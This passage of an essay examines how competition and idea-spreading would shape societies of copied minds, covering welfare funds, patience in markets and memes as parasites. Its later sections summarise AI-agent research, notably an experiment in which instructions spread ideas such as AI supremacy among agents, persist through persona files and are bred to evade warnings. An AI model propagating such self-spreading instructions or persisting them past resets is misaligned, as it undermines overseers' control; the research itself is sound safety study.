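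Self-interest could supply some of the missing concern. A lineage that prospers today may be obsolete next year, so it might prefer to join a group that looks after obsolete members. Millidge raises John Rawls's idea of choosing the rules of society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing one's own place in it. Uncertainty about the future can have a similar effect. If each lineage has a 5% chance of becoming obsolete in the coming year, then on average 95 lineages would support every 5 obsolete ones, and a fund that takes 2% of the contributors' income could pay each obsolete lineage 38% of a normal income.

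Such a fund would work best when lineages couldn't predict who would need it. If Ben knows he is faster than Ada, he may refuse to share her risk. Biological humans would be poor candidates for membership because everyone would expect them to need support forever. The fund would also have to keep paying members who could do nothing about it if the payments stopped. Working members who expected to need the fund later would have a reason to insist that it keep paying them.

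### What states need from their people

A state that depends on its people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers has a practical reason to treat them well. *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, examines what happens when technology changes that dependence. It argues that states must adopt forms of society that can compete with their rivals', so "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people" (quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025).

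MacInnes presented joint work with Dafoe on the subject at the July 2025 workshop, and Schaeffer (2025), who was in the audience, summarises the argument in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*. A society's institutions affect both its people's wellbeing and how well it competes, so competition selects among institutions over time. Schaeffer couldn't tell whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. The premises are close to platitudes, but they lead to the more surprising conclusion that when competition is strong enough, a technology that seems benign can leave people worse off by giving an advantage to institutions that limit their welfare.

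The model in *Anarchy as Architect* compares possible societies by their welfare and their competitiveness. Technology determines which combinations are possible, and competition removes those that are too weak. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the arrival of fighting machines adds the last two societies to the first two:

| Society | Welfare | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Small warrior elite | 3 | 60 |
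| Large citizen army | 7 | 100 |
| Machine army, citizens well supported | 9 | 120 |
| Machine army, citizens neglected | 2 | 150 |

Suppose a state survives only if it has at least 90% of the strength of the strongest possible society. Before the machines, only the society with a citizen army survives, and welfare is 7. Once the machines arrive, a state needs a strength of 135, so only the society that neglects its citizens survives. Welfare falls to 2, although the machines made 9 possible. If competition were milder and the threshold were 75%, or 112.5, the society that supports its citizens could also survive.

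MacInnes and his co-authors find historical examples in metalworking. Bronze was scarce and equipped a small elite who fought from chariots and dominated everyone else, while iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population. The blog Broadstreet's *Blood and Iron* describes a study in which the number of independent polities in an area fell by around 50% with the arrival of bronze, as larger and richer ones conquered the rest. After iron spread, small, poor communities could afford weapons comparable to the elite's, and in Greece a few Mycenaean kingdoms gave way to hundreds of city-states.

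The number of states is an indirect measure of how well they treat people. Castañeda Garza notes in *When technology levels* that historical sociologists have long thought broad military participation makes societies more equal, but that the idea is hard to test. In many Greek cities, farmers who could afford armour gained a say, but this benefit did not extend to the large numbers of slaves those cities kept.

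Other research suggests that technology and foreign rivals matter less. Bowles and Mattia Fochesato studied how lasting inequalities of wealth began. In the Santa Fe Institute's *How a 5,000-year-old technology, politics, and culture led to modern wealth inequality*, Bowles says these required new technology, the state and cultural changes. He thinks the effect of AI that displaces labour will also depend on politics, particularly on whether economic elites can gain more power and more control of the technology. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* questions the theory that competition between states drives rulers to extract more from their subjects. In its model, competition within each state leads rulers to take as much as they can, however much outside competition they face. If that is right, rulers with no foreign rivals could still treat powerless people badly.

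Among emulations, much would depend on who owned the hardware. If it were scarce and expensive, a few owners could run as many workers and soldiers as they needed and replace any who objected, much as bronze let a small elite dominate. If it were cheap and widely owned, as iron was, dissatisfied minds could leave and run themselves elsewhere. Even then, a mind too poor to buy hardware would depend on someone's goodwill.

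### Patell's two states

Liam Patell, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, replied to MacInnes at the same workshop with a model from evolutionary game theory. The organisers' *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* reports that, with only two states, the model has an equilibrium that maintains welfare. Competition between states therefore doesn't always force them to sacrifice their citizens' welfare.

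The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows one way this could happen. Suppose each of two states can support its citizens or divert the money to weapons. If both divert it, neither gains an advantage and both populations suffer. Each might hold back as long as the other does, because it can see the other rearm and respond in kind. With fifty states, rearming against one offender threatens the other forty-eight, which may rearm in turn. Willis and colleagues' AI assistants had similar trouble in groups of 64.

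Two states could also get stuck with both diverting the money. To avoid this, they would need to start with some restraint or agree on it. A two-state world might not last if a colony or a runaway lineage could become a third power.

If two states reached an equilibrium that preserved welfare, it would protect only those whose welfare they already valued. They could maintain it for centuries for the sake of their citizens while both denied citizenship to the copied minds who did most of the work.

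## Would selection favour patience and long-term planning?

Copied minds without citizenship might still live well if someone who cared about them could afford to support them. Whether such a person would exist in a thousand years depends partly on who saves. Under some conditions, patient people end up owning almost everything. Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, argues that this is good because people's wishes for the distant future are mostly kind.

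### How patience wins in a market

Economists describe a person's patience with a discount factor. Someone with a discount factor of 0.98 cares 98% as much about a benefit next year as about the same benefit now. Suppose Ada's discount factor is 0.98 and Omar's is 0.96. They start with equal wealth, earn the same return on it, and have logarithmic utility, which means that doubling their spending always adds the same amount to their satisfaction. People like this spend a fixed fraction of their wealth each year, equal to one minus the discount factor. Ada spends 2% and Omar spends 4%, so her wealth relative to his grows each year by a factor of 0.98/0.96, whatever the return. Over a century this comes to

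(0.98/0.96)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7.9

If Ada started with 1% of the world's wealth and everyone else were like Omar, she would own 7% after a century, half after about 223 years and 99.7% after 500. If they were all emulations running a hundred times faster than humans, and spent the same fractions in each year of their own experience, she would own half after a little over two calendar years.

Accurate beliefs matter as well as patience. Someone who overestimates the chance of a boom will buy too many investments that pay in a boom and too few that pay in a slump. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that among traders with the same discount factor, those who predict accurately prosper most. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found that discount factors and beliefs entirely determine who survives, provided trade is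 so efficient that nobody can gain without somebody else losing. In the simplest case, each trader has a survival index

ln β − Σ p ln(p/q)

Here β is the discount factor, p is the true probability of an event, and q is the probability the trader gives it. The sum covers all possible events and measures how wrong the trader's beliefs are, with zero meaning they are exactly right. If a trader's index is below the highest in the market, their share of consumption shrinks towards zero.

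Suppose booms and slumps are equally likely each year, and four traders differ as follows:

| Trader | Discount factor | Believed chance of a boom | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.98 | 50% | −0.020 |
| Ben | 0.98 | 60% | −0.0406 |
| Omar | 0.96 | 50% | −0.0408 |
| Cleo | 0.98 | 70% | −0.107 |

Ada eventually owns everything. Without her, Ben would outlast Omar, but his wealth relative to Omar's would typically take over 3,000 years to double. Misjudging the chance of a boom by ten percentage points therefore removes almost all the advantage of Ben's patience. Cleo is as patient as Ada but does worst of all. Plans for the distant future could easily contain larger errors than hers, so patience without good forecasting may help little.

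Blume and Easley found that, among traders who learn from experience, the market favours those who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and who initially considered the truth possible. Within this group, it favours those with fewer unknown quantities to estimate.

A dislike of risk or of uneven spending can slow the process without changing who wins. If Ada and Omar both had a relative risk aversion of 2, twice that of logarithmic utility, her spending would grow only 2.8-fold relative to his in a century.

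### Incomplete markets

These results assume complete markets, in which people can trade a claim on every possible future event. Omar can sell his wages for the year 2100, or insure himself against losing his job in a particular slump. He keeps selling claims on his future income to pay for what he wants now, until nearly everything he earns belongs to people like Ada. An emulation in his position might be unable to pay for its own hardware. Laws could protect it by forbidding such sales. James Hughes's proposal that emulations keep at least 30% of their processing time would do this, since an emulation could never sell all of its time, however impatient it was.

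Real markets are incomplete, which may change whom selection favours. Blume and Easley show that preferences other than patience can affect who survives in such markets. Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, find that even impatient traders with incorrect beliefs can survive. Suppose Ben wrongly expects to lose his job any day, and nobody will sell him insurance. His mistake may lead him to save half his income, as a patient person might, and grow richer than someone who is more patient and better informed.

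Even when markets work well, accurate forecasters don't always drive out the rest. Kogan, Ross and colleagues found that they do if there is an upper limit on either the economy's resources or people's relative risk aversion, but that the result can't be extended much further. The theory also assumes that people maximise expected utility according to their own beliefs, which real people, and so emulations of them, often fail to do.

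### Why evolution left people impatient

If competition rewards patience, it may seem odd that billions of years of it produced animals as impatient as humans. Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, start from a standard answer, which is that natural selection should make animals discount future offspring at a rate equal to

population growth rate + death rate

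The death rate matters because an animal that postpones having offspring may die first. Population growth matters because early offspring can have offspring of their own. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, point out that if a population multiplies by λ each year, one offspring today can have λ offspring next year, so it takes λ offspring next year to equal one now. They suggest that birds live longer than ground-dwelling mammals of similar size partly because fewer predators kill them. A bird gains more from maintaining its body because it is more likely to be alive to benefit.

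The same reasoning shows when a lineage of emulations should copy and when it should save. Suppose each of Ben's copies works for a year, pays for some new copies and is then deleted. Each of Ada's copies works for two years and invests its earnings in training before it pays for new copies and is deleted. In an expanding economy, one of Ben's copies can pay for 2 new ones after a year, and one of Ada's can pay for 3 after two years. In a crowded economy, one of Ben's can pay for an average of 1.1 new copies after a year, and one of Ada's can pay for an average of 1.3 after two years.

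| Economy | Ben's lineage after two years | Ada's lineage after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding | 4 times as large | 3 times as large |
| Crowded | 1.21 times as large | 1.3 times as large |

Ben does better while the economy is expanding, and Ada does better once it is crowded. If the number of emulations doubled every month, a copy made today would be worth 4,096 copies made a year from now, and hardly any training would be worth the delay. Once the hardware was full and the population stopped growing, only the death rate would remain in the formula. At an annual death rate of 4%, a benefit a century away would get about 2% of the weight of an immediate one. If backups reduced the death rate to 0.1%, the same benefit would get 90%.

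This is consistent with the market result, where Omar loses ground because he spends his wealth on himself. In the biological theory, an early copy is an investment, and waiting means giving up its return. A mind that cared only about the size of its lineage in a thousand years would also copy itself as fast as it could while there was room.

### Would exact copies be more patient than children?

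Sexual reproduction might have made people more impatient than this formula implies. The anthropologist Alan Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, considers a mother who can give something up now to benefit her daughter a generation later. Their relatedness is 0.5, so by Hamilton's rule the daughter must gain more than twice what her mother gives up. If a generation lasts 28.9 years and the population isn't growing, this implies an annual discount rate of

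ln 2 / 28.9 ≈ 2.4%

which is close to long-term interest rates. An exact copy shares everything with the original, so for emulations this source of impatience would disappear.

Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, argue that his 2% interest rate doesn't follow, because parents need not make the kind of transfer he assumes. A mother helping her newborn at age 25 would imply a rate of 2.8%, while one doing so at 30 would imply 2.3%, and both can't be the market rate. Robson and colleagues add that sex may make people more patient. It leads parents to put their own survival further ahead of their children's, and someone who is likely to survive has more reason to care about later years. We therefore can't assume that copying would make minds more patient just because it replaced sex.

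Ageing may matter more. A commenter on one of Hanson's posts argues that people discount the future mainly because they expect to be old in it. Rogers's model predicts that young adults are the most impatient, partly because people have fewer children as they age. He estimates that a woman of 20 should value a benefit about half as much if she won't receive it until she is 40. Emulations wouldn't have to age physically, but they would start with attitudes that evolved in ageing bodies. A lineage started from a scan of a 20-year-old might therefore be more impatient than one started from the same person at 50.

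People also seem to be more impatient than the basic theory predicts. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates that people discount the future by as much as 12 to 20% a year. Hunter-gatherers probably died at a rate of 1 to 4% a year, depending on their age, and the population hardly grew over most of human evolution. In *Natural selection and saving*, Collins describes an earlier theory in which selection leads people to save at the rate that gives every generation the highest sustainable consumption, but people in rich Western countries save much less. Selection among emulations would therefore start with a population that could become much more patient.

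### Risks that copies share

Copying also changes which gambles are worth taking. Suppose an investment is equally likely to triple a stake or cut it to a fifth, so that on average it multiplies the stake by 1.6. A lineage of a thousand copies could divide its wealth among them, have each make a separate such investment, and share the results equally before the next round. About half the copies would win each time, so the lineage's wealth would grow by close to 60% a round.

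If all thousand copies put their money into the same investment, they would win or lose together. One win and one loss would leave them with 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 of what they had. Their typical growth factor per round would be the geometric mean of 3 and 0.2, which is √0.6, or about 0.77, so they would lose nearly a quarter of their wealth per round.

After ten rounds, copies who invested separately would have about 110 times their original wealth, while those who invested together would typically have 8% of theirs. The shared gamble also averages a 110-fold gain, but more than half of that average comes from the 1-in-1,024 chance of winning every round. In 62% of cases, a lineage that invests together would end up poorer than it began.

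A human who repeatedly stakes all his savings is in the same position as the lineage that invests together, because he has only one set of savings. Copying could therefore make it sensible to take risks that would be reckless for one person, as long as the copies took them separately. Shared risks still call for caution. A lineage would typically grow its wealth fastest, by about 11% a round, if it put 37.5% into the shared gamble each round and kept the rest safe.

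Robson and Samuelson explain that in a simple population where everyone reproduces once, growth depends on the arithmetic mean of the number of offspring if individuals face separate risks, and on the geometric mean, which is lower, if they all face the same risk together. For example, a population in which each member separately has a 90% chance of surviving each year can last indefinitely if its members have enough offspring, but a population with a 10% chance each year that everybody dies will certainly die out eventually.

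Things are more complicated when individuals can reproduce at several ages. In *Evolved attitudes to idiosyncratic and aggregate risk in age-structured populations*, Robson and Samuelson (2019) found conditions in which shared risks to the fertility of the young increase a population's growth. In *The evolution of risk attitudes with fertility thresholds*, Robson and Samuelson (2022) found that, under other conditions, selection can produce an arbitrarily strong aversion to shared risks.

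Copies of one mind might share risks without realising it. If every copy of Ada trusts the same faulty forecast, they may invest in a thousand different companies and still all lose their money together. A single software flaw could also destroy them all. A lineage could protect itself by keeping its copies different, but it would lose some of the trust that comes from having identical values.

Shared risks can also favour impatience, which may help explain why people discount the future so steeply. Suppose a population doubles every year for nine years, then a crash in the tenth leaves one in 512 alive. The population's average growth over the ten years is zero, but a lineage that postpones copying by a year still falls behind the others by a factor of two. The crash doesn't close that gap, because it kills the same share of every lineage. Selection therefore favours lineages that copy as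 early as possible.

The result changes if the crash spares some resources. Suppose Ada's lineage keeps 1% of its wealth in a vault that survives the crash. This slows its growth slightly, but after the crash its wealth relative to its rivals' is still nearly six times what it was ten years earlier. So shared disasters favour early copying over saving unless some lineage can prepare for them.

### Christiano's argument

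Like Millidge, Christiano doubts that competition must remove empathy. He argues that evolution doesn't favour self-interest as such. Suppose he wants to fill the universe with happy people and a rival wants to fill it with copies of herself. He will first acquire and defend resources, as she does, and spend them later on making people happy, because otherwise she would take over the universe. He relies on an early form of the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that agents with good values can copy any rival's strategy.

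He gives two reasons why evolution has not worked this way so far. Animals rarely work backwards from a distant goal, so only those with a direct drive to eat, mate and fight multiply. Humans can plan, but they can't reliably pass on their values. Children develop their own opinions, and a charitable foundation's aims gradually come to resemble those of the people it can hire. If minds could choose their successors' values, selection would act on values directly.

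Christiano expects competition to select for patience. Patient investors accumulate more wealth. People who care about the future may have more children to influence it. Politicians who care about the state of the country in a hundred years will use their power to shape that future rather than to win victories today. After a thousand years, the most influential values will be those of people who cared about what would happen that far ahead.

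What such people want therefore matters a great deal. Christiano thinks most selfish desires concern the near future, while people's hopes for the distant future are closer to their stated moral views. Few people want a large share of civilisation's resources for themselves, and many would like their values to improve with reflection. He guesses that, by his standards, a future based on humanity's combined long-term wishes would be about a tenth as good as one based on his own, and probably not as little as a thousandth as good. He admits his evidence comes mostly from academics and intellectuals.

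He also thinks that deliberate altruism would produce most of the future's value even if altruists controlled only 1% of the resources, because other people would have little reason to create large numbers of happy minds. This seems plausible if the other 99% goes to harmless purposes, but is less reassuring if some of it is used for torture or war.

Emulations would fit part of Christiano's argument unusually well, since an exact copy has the same values as its original. A commenter on his post doubted that minds with stable values could compete with other designs unless one such mind already ruled everything. Christiano answered that a competitor that can't reason about the future should lose in the long run unless it first wins an irreversible victory. He put the chance of coming through the transition with good values intact at between 50% and 90%.

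Christiano expects preferences about oneself to die out, because an ordinary selfish person has little reason to care what happens after her death. Copying weakens this part of the argument too, because a selfish emulation might expect her lineage to be alive in a thousand years and want it to be rich. She would then save as carefully as an altruist, so altruists would be more patient than egoists only if the egoists expected to die.

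Altruists may also have to choose between helping now and having influence later. Suppose Omar and a rival save equally well, except that Omar gives 1% of his wealth each year to obsolete lineages. After a century, his wealth relative to his rival's has fallen by 63%, just as it would have if he had spent the money on holidays. Selection would favour an altruist who let people suffer today so that she could help more people later, but if the competition never ended, she would always have a reason to postpone helping.

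### Hanson on the long view

Hanson also expects selection to favour patience, and he looks forward to it. In *Long Views Are Coming*, he argues that life has always competed to control the future, but mostly through short-term behaviour, because long-term planning is difficult. Predators plan for a few moments of a chase. Farmers came to save grain for the winter and seed for the spring only after a great deal of cultural selection. Modern organisations can carry out modest plans over a few years. If competition continues for long enough, he expects groups that care about the distant future and plan well for it to emerge and eventually dominate.

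He calls the time when this begins "Long View Day" and thinks bringing it closer could be one of the best ways to help the future. He says people now tolerate avoidable risks to civilisation because they don't care enough about what comes later. Each country, firm or family that learned to plan further ahead would benefit itself and reduce this neglect. But he accepts that these groups might still fight over what the future should contain.

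In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson gives evidence that long-term planners do not yet dominate. Investments have long earned returns well above the rate of economic growth, so a patient group could buy influence over the future cheaply, yet hardly anybody tries. If the world's wealth grew by 2% a year, a fund that started with a millionth of it, earned 5% a year and spent nothing would match the entire world's wealth in about 480 years, though returns would surely fall long before then.

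Hanson suggests several reasons. Genes may still control how much people discount the future, as in Rogers's theory. People may be so bad at long-term planning that groups have learned not to trust long-term plans. Projects costing over a billion dollars usually run late and over budget, and often do more harm than good. Or cultures may be slow to learn, and have found ways of serving their long-term interests only in a few areas, such as converting people to a religion. Hanson leans towards this last explanation.

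A person who leaves money for a cause a century from now has to trust strangers to look after it, and they may steal it or change its purpose. An emulation could instead look after her own money for centuries, or check her successors' decisions against a saved copy of herself. Hanson also suggests putting slower emulations in charge of long-term decisions. An emulation that ran at a hundredth of human speed would experience a century as one year, so she wouldn't need to be unusually patient to care about what happens a century from now.

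That wouldn't make her forecasts better. Hanson thinks long-term plans are poor partly because nobody has to answer for them. A bad five-year plan can ruin a career, while someone who makes a fifty-year plan may have retired long before it fails. He proposes prediction markets, where people bet on future events and lose money when they are wrong, but says nobody has tried them much over long periods. A lineage of emulations could instead hold its planners responsible after fifty years, because the planners would still be there.

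Hanson also proposes freeing some organisations from close human control and letting competition select those that plan best. He admits that the winners might have preferences quite unlike those of the people alive at the time, and this worries him. But he fears that if people insist on controlling the future while caring little about it, they will go on neglecting it. He differs most from Christiano here, because Christiano is hopeful about the long-term values people already have, while Hanson is willing to risk values nobody has yet because he thinks neglect could be worse.

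### Crawford's fanatics

Religious and political fanatics, like altruists, may care about the distant future and have detailed plans for it. Crawford (2024) uses the replicator equation in *Should we expect the future to be good?* to show how this could undermine Christiano's conclusion.

Crawford begins with a world that contains only far-sighted altruists and short-sighted people. If the altruists always spread faster, they eventually make up nearly everyone. He says that with a 10% advantage they would go from 1% of the population to 5% in 7 steps, but his equation gives 16 or 17. After 7 steps they would make up only about 2%. The mistake doesn't affect his objection.

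Crawford then adds a group of fanatics. The altruists start at 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, the fanatics start at 0.2% and spread at 1.8, and everyone else spreads at 1. Solving his equation gives these shares:

| Step | Altruists | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 7% | 4% | 89% |
| 8 | 20% | 44% | 36% |
| 12 | 12% | 85% | 3% |
| 16 | 4% | 96% | 0.1% |
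| 20 | 1% | 99% | less than 0.01% |

After four steps, the altruists are growing rapidly and still outnumber the fanatics. Their share peaks at just over 20% between steps 8 and 9 and then declines. They grow at first because they compete mainly with short-sighted people, and their growth ends when short-sighted people become scarce.

Crawford chose the rates to make his point, and he concedes that no fanatical group is likely to spread faster than altruists forever. Fanatics often do well in times of fear and lose their followers later. In his example, altruists start at 5% of the population and spread at a steady rate of 1.5. Ten fanatical groups, each with 9.5% of the population, take turns spreading at a rate of 2 for one step and then at 0.8. Some fanatical group is growing faster than the altruists at every step, but each group spreads quickly in only one step out of ten. After ten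 steps, the altruists make up about 95% of the population. The result depends on average rates over a long period, and nobody knows what those would be.

A group's power also depends on more than its size. Crawford thinks altruists may gain influence because they reason well and cooperate, while fanatics may gain it because they are willing to silence opponents and take control by force. Altruists who worry about making a terrible mistake, or who suspect that their own values are wrong, may hesitate when others don't. Short-sighted people can also change the distant future by accident. Crawford's example is Donald Trump's withdrawal of the United States from the Paris climate agreement in his first term, which could have had long-term effects whether or not he cared about them.

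His point about hesitation is weaker than his point about fanatics. An altruist can save money for centuries without doing anything drastic, and hesitating over irreversible decisions may keep her from ruining herself. Hesitation is a serious disadvantage if a rival can permanently lock in its own values, because her savings are useless after that. Fanatics are a problem for Christiano even if no rival can do this, since they can meet his requirement of patience as well as anyone.

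Suppose far-sighted altruists start with 3% of the world's wealth, equally patient and equally well-informed fanatics start with 1%, and everyone else is less patient. In complete markets, the altruists will eventually own about 75% of everything and the fanatics about 25%. Selection shrinks everyone else's share towards zero but leaves the ratio between the altruists' and fanatics' wealth unchanged, so the fanatics would end up with the 75% if they had started with the 3%.

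## Which memes would spread among copied minds?

Crawford's fanatics could outgrow the altruists by saving and multiplying, but they could also convert altruists to their cause. An idea that wins converts can spread even if it makes its holders poorer or gets them deleted. Whether such ideas would flourish among copied minds depends largely on how ideas pass between minds. Biologists have studied a similar question about parasites.

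### Ideas as parasites

A parasite that passes only from parent to offspring needs its host to have offspring, so strains that weaken the host tend to die out, whereas a parasite that passes between unrelated hosts can do more damage and still spread. In 1993 the biologist Allen Herre tested this on Panamanian fig wasps, which carry parasitic worms. In some wasp species, usually only one mother lays eggs in each fig, so her worms can infect only her own young. In others, several mothers share a fig and the worms can move to another mother's brood. The worms did more harm in species whose mothers shared figs.

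Harming its host doesn't in itself help a parasite spread. When scientists released the myxoma virus in Australia in 1950 to control rabbits, it killed over 99% of those it infected. Within a few years milder strains had become more common, because rabbits infected with them lived longer, giving mosquitoes more time to carry the virus to others.

Memes can spread by both routes. Suppose a rare meme leads its hosts to spend so much time preaching that they make 10% fewer copies of themselves per step than other minds do. They also convert new hosts equal to 15% of their own number. The number of carriers, relative to everyone else, then changes each step by a factor of

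1.15 × 0.9 = 1.035

so the meme grows by 3.5% per step, although it harms everyone who holds it. Without conversion it would shrink by 10%. Here are some other invented cases:

| Meme | Effect on hosts' copying | New converts per 100 carriers | Change per step while rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful habit, only inherited | +5% | 0 | +5% |
| Harmful creed, only inherited | −10% | 0 | −10% |
| Harmful creed, wins converts | −10% | 15 | +3.5% |
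| Ruinous creed, wins more converts | −40% | 30 | −22% |

The creed that grows by 3.5% keeps spreading after it becomes common. If minds meet at random, carriers meet fewer unconverted minds as the creed spreads, but each unconverted mind meets more carriers. Starting from 1% of the population, the creed reaches half after about 123 steps and eventually reaches nearly everyone. By then, nearly every mind copies itself 10% less than it otherwise would. After another 22 steps, a separate population that started at the same size and never encountered the creed would be about ten times as large as the converted one.

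The psychologist Susan Blackmore argued in *The Meme Machine* (1999) that memes spread whenever people copy them, whether or not this benefits people or their genes. For example, a celibate priest doesn't pass on his genes, but he has more time to teach his religion to other people's children. She also thought that threats against doubters and praise for those who believe without evidence protect religions.

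Blackmore's account explains how harmful ideas can last, but not how common they will be. That depends on quantities nobody has measured for most ideas. In the example, the creed would die out if every 100 carriers made fewer than about 11 converts instead of 15.

### Templates, resets and shared weaknesses

Copies inherit every meme in the saved state, or template, they are made from, so copying favours memes that help a lineage earn money. If Ada picks up a creed that slows her work, her owner can either go back to a template saved before she picked it up or lose business to someone who does.

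A meme that helps a lineage may still harm its members or outsiders. The belief that a copy's suffering doesn't matter might make Ada's copies work longer hours without complaint. Contempt for other lineages might make them tougher negotiators. Parasite theory suggests that inherited memes will seldom reduce the number of their hosts, but it gives no reason to expect the hosts to be happy or to treat others well.

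Shulman proposed resetting copies to keep them loyal, but resets would also erase any idea a copy had picked up since its state was saved. Suppose each carrier of a rare meme converts 0.15 others per day, and resets come at random. The meme can spread only if carriers keep it for more than 6.7 days on average. With an average of five days between resets, a hundred carriers would convert only 75 others before being reset, so the meme would die out.

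But frequent resets could also favour more harmful memes among those that survive. A parasite gains little by sparing a host that will soon die anyway. Likewise, if owners delete each copy after an hour, a creed could spread just as well even if it would ruin a copy's career within a month. The memes that did well among short-lived copies would be those that won converts very quickly, or that led their hosts to write something down for the next copy to read.

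Copies of one mind are also likely to be persuaded by the same pitches. Suppose a persuader tries 1,000 different sales pitches on a million minds, and each pitch works on one mind in a thousand. If the minds are all different, each pitch persuades about 1,000 of them. If they are all copies of Ada, most pitches persuade nobody, but there is a 63% chance that at least one persuades nearly all of them. The average number of converts per pitch is the same in both cases, but the number varies much more from pitch to pitch among Ada's copies.

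A persuader who stole a copy of Ada could reset her after every failure until they found a pitch that worked, all in private. Her owner could run the same search first and add a warning to the template, and a warning that protected one copy should protect the rest. Shared weaknesses therefore favour whoever tests first, rather than always favouring harmful memes. But the persuader needs to find only one pitch that the owner missed.

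### Retelling experiments

Researchers can't yet study memes among emulations, but they can watch ideas pass between language models. Many use transmission chains, in which one participant retells a text and each later participant retells the previous version. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) traces the method to Frederic Bartlett, who used it to study how memories change when people repeatedly reproduce them.

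In 2023 Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield ran such chains with a language model. It showed several biases also found in people, such as a tendency to preserve negative information, threats and gender stereotypes. Perez, Kovač and colleagues used longer chains in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024). They gave 20 texts to six models with an instruction to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They ran five chains of 50 steps for each combination of text, model and instruction, 1,800 in all, and measured how each text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length changed.

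To see whether different texts ended up alike, they fitted a straight line to the results:

final value = I + s × initial value

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process brings every text closer to I/(1 − s), which they call an attractor. Suppose I is 8, s is 0.2 and the property is difficulty, measured in years of schooling. A text that starts at 20 would move to 12 after one chain, then to 10.4, and eventually to 10. A text that starts at 5 would also end up at 10.

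Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. Looser instructions gave stronger attractors. Toxicity had the strongest attractor and quickly fell to almost nothing. Results after one retelling could poorly predict results after fifty. In one comparison, the texts from Mistral's model were less toxic than those from a small Llama model at first, but after nine retellings the Llama model's texts were much less toxic.

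This is encouraging about politeness, because the toxicity measure looks for rude or disrespectful language. A polite slander could get a low toxicity score and still do harm, and Acerbi and Stubbersfield's results suggest that retelling might preserve it. The texts also didn't compete, so the experiment shows how retelling changes a meme but not which memes win. Its main lesson for copied minds is that small biases can add up. If a rumour passes through fifty copies of Ada, each will tend to distort it in the same direction, whereas the biases of fifty different people might partly cancel out.

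### Ideas that spread between AI agents

A more recent experiment, *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), did select among memes. A language model wrote instructions meant to lead an AI agent to adopt an idea and pass it on. The researchers tested how well each version spread, then had the model alter the versions over several generations. Some ideas were benign, such as a love of whales, and others were harmful, such as the supremacy of AI over humans.

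In the first set-up, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and one of them started with the idea and could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as infected if its memory file clearly advocated the idea by the end. AI supremacy spread among agents based on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those based on GPT-5.4 or two Claude models. The benign ideas spread more easily. Few agents adopted either kind of idea when the first agent could reach only one other and relied on that agent to tell the rest.

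The second set-up is closer to the question about resets. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost all memory of the conversation, keeping only their files. One of these was a persona file, which the software included in the agent's instructions whenever the agent started up. For memes that told agents to perform some action, 88% of newly infected agents had saved the meme in the persona file. Those agents infected 55% of the agents they met next, compared with only 17% for agents that had saved the meme elsewhere, mostly because the latter never brought it up.

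A meme spreads exponentially if each carrier meets more than 1/p new agents, where p is the chance of infecting each one. If p is 55%, two meetings are enough; if it is 17%, six are needed. Getting into the persona file therefore mattered much more than merely surviving the reset. For an emulation, the nearest equivalent would be getting into the template.

Many ideas changed as they spread. In one chain, a message about AI rights lost its claims about rights and became an invitation to treat other minds as real and keep a record of them. Diluted versions infected new agents about as often as the originals, which supports Blackmore's view that how well a meme spreads can be independent of its content. Versions that told agents to copy the text word for word changed much less.

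When Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' persona files, almost none became infected, even after the researchers bred new versions of the memes to get past the warning. Some of the warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the meme. Agents with work to do also spread memes less, mainly because they got distracted and forgot to pass them on.

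The experiment gives good evidence that ideas can survive resets, but weaker evidence that harmful ones are at a disadvantage. Harmful memes did badly because developers had trained the models to refuse them, not because infected agents made fewer copies. Emulations would have only ordinary human scruples, and nobody has compared those with trained refusals under the same conditions.

Some norms spread even though they are no better for anyone than the alternatives. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired up agents from groups of 24 and had each choose one of ten letters. Both agents gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five rounds and didn't know it belonged to a group. Agents running on three of the four models settled on a single letter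 within about 15 rounds of play across the group, and groups of 200 also reached agreement.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always chose a different letter. Once there were enough of them, the whole group switched. The share of the group needed varied with the model and the letter, and in earlier experiments with people it was about a quarter. Copying would make such a threshold easy to reach. If a quarter were enough, someone could overturn a custom in a community of 900 by adding 300 copies of one stubborn advocate of an alternative.

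Letters in a game are far simpler than moral norms, and *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites recent warnings that language models behave inconsistently in social simulations. But the mechanism doesn't require much intelligence, since agents kept a letter that had just worked and dropped one that had just failed.

Traits can sometimes pass between models through data that doesn't mention them. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) told a model to love a certain animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained another model on the numbers alone. In one test, the chance that the trained model named the wolf as its favourite animal rose from 9% to 50%. The chance was only 13% when they removed the standard opening instructions used during training, and the effect vanished when they retrained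 the whole model rather than a small add-on. Lineages that learned from one another's work might pick up hidden traits in a similar way, but this route looks unreliable.

### Stories from Moltbook

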